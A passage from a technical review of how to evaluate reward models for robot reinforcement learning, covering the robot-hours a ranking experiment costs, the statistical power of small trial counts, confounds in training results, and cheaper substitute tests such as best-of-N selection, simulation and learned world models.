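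Objects can also block the camera's view, as the tray's rim did in the experiments of Guan and colleagues. A text reward model receives the whole answer, but a robot's reward model may receive identical images of a success and a failure, and no amount of training data can then teach it to tell them apart. If a policy learns to produce such failures, any reward model that uses the same camera will score them like successes.

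## The cost and limits of policy training as the final test

Since a good offline score does not guarantee a good policy, a developer may prefer to train a policy on each candidate reward and count how often it succeeds. This is the most direct test, but it takes far more resources than an offline score. The usual 20 trials per policy are often too few to tell which of two rewards is better.

### What one training run costs

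Training runs on real robots are short compared with runs in simulation. Lee and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps per run on their WidowX arm. Each attempt lasted at most 70 steps, so a run needed at least 86 attempts, in addition to 20 that the base policy made beforehand to provide the first training data. Liang and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps in about 45 minutes, and people only had to reset the scene. In *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, success on four real tasks rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts.

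Some methods need more human labor. *BEE* (2026), a paper on training robots with human corrections, gives every method it compares 90 attempts on each of three real tasks. An operator watches the training and takes over whenever the robot is about to fail in a way it can't recover from.

Simulated runs can be much longer. In CriticHack, by Luo and colleagues, each run had 5,040 attempts of 300 steps, or about 1.5 million steps. At a minute per attempt, the same run would take a real robot 84 hours.

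Published robot times may leave out much of the time an experiment takes. *Mulligan* (2026), a paper on efficient data collection, reports only recorded robot time, which excludes resets, object placement and operator pauses. On a cable-routing task, the whole session took about three times as long as the recordings.

The reward model adds computation to policy training. A reward given at the end of each attempt needs one query per attempt, while a reward given at every step can need 10,000 queries per run. In their July 2026 survey of progress rewards, Zhang and colleagues consider large models too slow to query at every control step. They suggest a small model for frequent updates and a larger one for important or uncertain moments. Simply querying less often can hurt performance, since Wu and colleagues' policies did worse when each score was kept for longer.

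### The bill for ranking ten rewards

Suppose a team wants to rank ten reward models on five real tasks, with three training runs for each combination of reward and task. That makes 150 runs. The estimate below rests on these assumptions:

- A run takes 10,000 steps and 45 minutes, including resets.
- An attempt lasts 100 steps on average, so a run has 100 attempts.
- Each trained policy gets 20 test trials, and the base policy gets 60 per task.
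- A test trial takes one minute, including the reset.
- The team also trains 15 policies on human labels, to show what an accurate reward achieves.

| Item | Calculation | Robot hours |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the ten rewards | 150 runs × 45 minutes | 112.5 |
| Training on human labels | 15 runs × 45 minutes | 11.3 |
| Testing the trained policies | 165 policies × 20 trials | 55.0 |
| Testing the base policy | 5 tasks × 60 trials | 5.0 |
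| Total | | 183.8 |

The total is 23 eight-hour days on one robot, with about 20,100 scene resets. The ten reward models would need 15,000 queries to score only finished attempts, or 1.5 million to score every step.

This figure is optimistic because it leaves out repairs and any tuning of the training method for each reward. The session time may also be too low. If the 45 minutes covered only robot movement and sessions took three times as long, as in the cable-routing task, the total would be 431 hours, or 54 days. With runs as long as CriticHack's, training on the ten rewards alone would take 12,600 hours, or 525 days without a break.

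### How much 20 trials can show

On Liang and colleagues' bowl task, the policy trained on RoboReward succeeded in 11 of 20 trials and the one trained on Robometer in 17. For a measured success rate p̂ over n trials, the Wilson method gives a 95% interval of

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

In 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 34% to 74% with 11 successes and 64% to 95% with 17. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, even 20 successes in 20 trials give a lower bound of 83.2%.

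Overlapping intervals don't show whether two policies differ, so the difference needs its own test. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.08. The usual large-sample test gives 0.04, but it is less reliable with so few trials. A 30-point gap is therefore borderline evidence of a difference at this sample size.

Smaller gaps are much harder to detect. If one policy truly succeeds 70% of the time and another 80%, the worse one will score higher in 18% of comparisons with 20 trials each, and the two will tie in another 11%. The number of trials per policy that detects a true difference 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

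n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their mean. For 70% and 80%, n is 294. *Physical AI* gives 356 for 60% and 70%, which agrees with the same formula.

*RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, recommends at least 100 attempts per task to tell apart policies that differ by less than 10 points, but that minimum is too low. With 100 attempts, the confidence interval around a single success rate near 50% is about 10 points either way, and a comparison of 70% with 80% would detect the difference only about 37% of the time.

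Comparing two policies can take fewer trials if they are tested in matched pairs, with both policies starting from the same object positions. Only the pairs where one policy succeeds and the other fails affect the comparison. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review, estimates that 57 matched pairs can distinguish policies whose success rates differ by 20 percentage points, although the number depends on how often their outcomes differ. Without matching, distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 70% one takes about 93 trials per policy.

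Luo and colleagues' two robot studies show the value of a larger, better-planned test. The first had 40 trials per policy and one training run per reward. Wrong-object failures rose from 22.5% to 37.5% after Robometer training, but a change that large would occur by chance 22% of the time. The second had 120 rounds, each testing the base policy, a Robometer policy and a ground-truth policy in random order. In 26 rounds only the Robometer policy made a wrong-object failure, and in 9 only the ground-truth policy did. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 0.6% of the time.

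A developer can also save trials by stopping early, but needs a test designed for it. Checking an ordinary test after every trial and stopping once the result looks significant produces too many false discoveries. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduces a test that allows such checks while controlling the error rate. *Physical AI* reports a saving of up to 32% of trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the idea to measures more informative than success or failure.

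None of these methods removes the variation between training runs. Test trials measure one policy, and the same reward may train a better or worse one next time. Suppose the true success rates of such policies have a standard deviation σ around an average p. With k training runs and m trials per run, the standard error of the measured average is

√(σ²/k + p(1 − p)/(km))

With σ at 10 points and p at 75%, 60 trials of one policy give a standard error of 11.5 points, while 20 trials of each of three policies give 8.0 points. On real robots, σ is mostly unknown because most robot tests of these rewards used one policy per reward and task. It seems small in CriticHack's simulator, where eight runs with the ground-truth reward raised success by 11.7 to 17.6 points.

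Under the same assumptions, the 184-hour experiment would reliably distinguish two rewards only if their average success over the five tasks differed by about 14 points or more. Ten rewards also make 45 pairs, so a few pairs would probably look significantly different by chance even if all ten rewards were equally good. Correcting for this would require even larger gaps.

### What else a training result measures

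Even a precisely measured success rate depends on more than the reward. Zhang and colleagues separate three questions about a progress reward: whether it measures progress faithfully, whether it still does so on new tasks and robots, and whether it is useful for learning. Training a policy tests the last of these, and only for one combination of exploration, policy architecture, reset procedure and environment.

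A policy can therefore improve for the wrong reason, as it did in CriticHack's stacking task when the target was in the position to which Robometer gave higher rewards. A developer who tested only that arrangement would have concluded that the reward could recognise the target.

The training algorithm can also determine whether a reward helps or hurts the policy. On the drawer task, Robometer raised success by 8.4 points when Luo and colleagues trained the whole action-generating network. Success fell in all five runs that started from the same diffusion policy but trained only the noise selector. Both methods raised success with a ground-truth reward, so both could learn the task.

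The highest success rate training can reach also differs between tasks. If the success rates Lee and colleagues reached with human labels are the practical limits, RoboReward achieved 64% of the possible gain on the monkey task and 88% on the drawer task. Liang and colleagues did not train a robot policy on human labels, so it is unclear how much a policy could have improved on Robometer's 85%.

Human help during training also influences the result. In *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model*, interventions improved sample efficiency by a further 50%. Operators who step in before a failure also keep the robot away from behaviour that the reward might score wrongly. A weak reward may then look safe because it was never tested on that behaviour.

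Finally, a good result applies to only one use of the reward. Zhang and colleagues note that planning requires more of a reward than recognising success does, because the reward has to compare actions the robot has not yet taken. A reward that correctly identifies finished tasks may give no guidance before the task is finished.

These influences are manageable if researchers test every reward with the same base policy, algorithm, training budget and reset procedure, and include a ground-truth reward as a control. The comparison is then fair for that setup, but the rewards might rank differently in another.

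### Cheaper substitutes

Several tests need fewer resources than full policy training and examine part of what it would reveal. For most of them, the link to the policy's final success is unmeasured or only partly known.

| Test | Can detect | Can miss | Evidence of a link to training results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring the base policy's rollouts | Known failures with high scores | Behaviour that appears only during training | Nine correct predictions about wrong-object failures |
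| Best-of-N selection | Failures that win as selection gets stricter | New behaviour, slow learning | Language models only |
| Training in simulation | Harm that develops during training | Errors specific to real images and contacts | One harm confirmed on a robot |
| Training in a learned world model | Much the same, without a hand-built simulator | Reward errors hidden by errors in the generated video | Gains from one reward confirmed on a robot |
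| Short training runs | Early harm, slow learning | Later overoptimization | Across tasks, but not across rewards |

Scoring the base policy's rollouts takes the least effort because one labelled batch serves every reward. CriticHack's check used 120 to 512 rollouts. At that number per task, comparing ten rewards on five tasks would take 600 to 2,560 rollouts, or 10 to 43 robot hours at a minute each. But the check predicts only whether a named failure will become more common, and nobody has shown that it can rank rewards by the final success of the policies they train.

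Best-of-N selection can use the same batch. Sort M stored rollouts from the highest score to the lowest, and let yᵢ be 1 if rollout i succeeded and 0 if it failed. If N of them are drawn at random, the chance that the one with the highest score is a success is

Σ yᵢ · C(M − i, N − 1) / C(M, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is 0 if b is larger than a. For example, suppose five rollouts in order of score are a failure, two successes and two more failures. The success rate is 40% for N = 1, 50% for N = 2 and 20% for N = 4, because the failure at the top wins more often as N grows. The rollouts should share a starting position. Otherwise the reward may simply pick those with an easy start.

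*RewardBench 2* showed that, in language models, a score that predicts best-of-N results well can predict reinforcement learning results poorly. No published test of these robot rewards compares best-of-N results with full training. CriticHack's selectors, which also chose among a fixed policy's existing behaviours, are a related case. Their success moved in the opposite direction from success under full training.

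Simulation allows many training runs with automatic labels and resets. Luo and colleagues' robot trials confirmed that policies trained on Robometer in simulation also open the wrong drawer more often in reality. However, the trials did not test whether training on the real robot would rank the rewards in the same order. The order might differ, because RoboReward worked on Lee and colleagues' robot but failed in Gumbsch and colleagues' MetaWorld tests. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* estimates that it would take several hundred paired trials to show which of two simulated tests better tracks real results.

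A learned world model can replace the simulator. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* adapted a video model to a robot using about four hours of unscripted remote-controlled play, then trained policies inside it with Qwen3-VL as the reward. On the real robot, success over four tasks rose from 60 to 86 of 120 trials, far more than chance would explain. This shows that the method can improve a policy, but because only one reward was tested, it doesn't show whether the method ranks rewards correctly.

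The quality of the world model strongly affects the result. On unfamiliar simulated objects, the same Qwen3-VL reward added 0.8 points with the general model, 13.8 after the model also trained on ten demonstrations, and 33.4 after it trained on 500 rollouts. The ranking of rewards can also change. Robometer and Qwen3-VL switched order on the suite with new goals, though chance may explain that reversal.

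Short training runs use the real training process but stop it early. The same study trained policies in the ordinary simulator with ground-truth rewards, using either 522 or 2,570 rollouts per suite. Success rose by an average of 4.5 points in the short runs and 15.4 in the long ones. The order of the four suites by gain was the same in both, although on the suite with long tasks the short run lowered success by 2.6 points and the long one raised it by 2.2. This is some evidence that short runs can show which tasks are easy to improve. Every run used the same reward, so the results don't show whether short runs can identify the best one.

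Stopping training early can also hide harm. In one CriticHack experiment, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7 points after a quarter of the training, a change too small to detect in any robot test that would be affordable.

Scoring the base policy's rollouts can still save robot time as a first screen. If it reduced ten rewards to three, the team would avoid 105 training runs and their tests, which take about 114 robot hours. The screen itself would take at most 43 hours. But it might reject the reward that would have trained the best policy, and the team would not find out without training on the rejected rewards.
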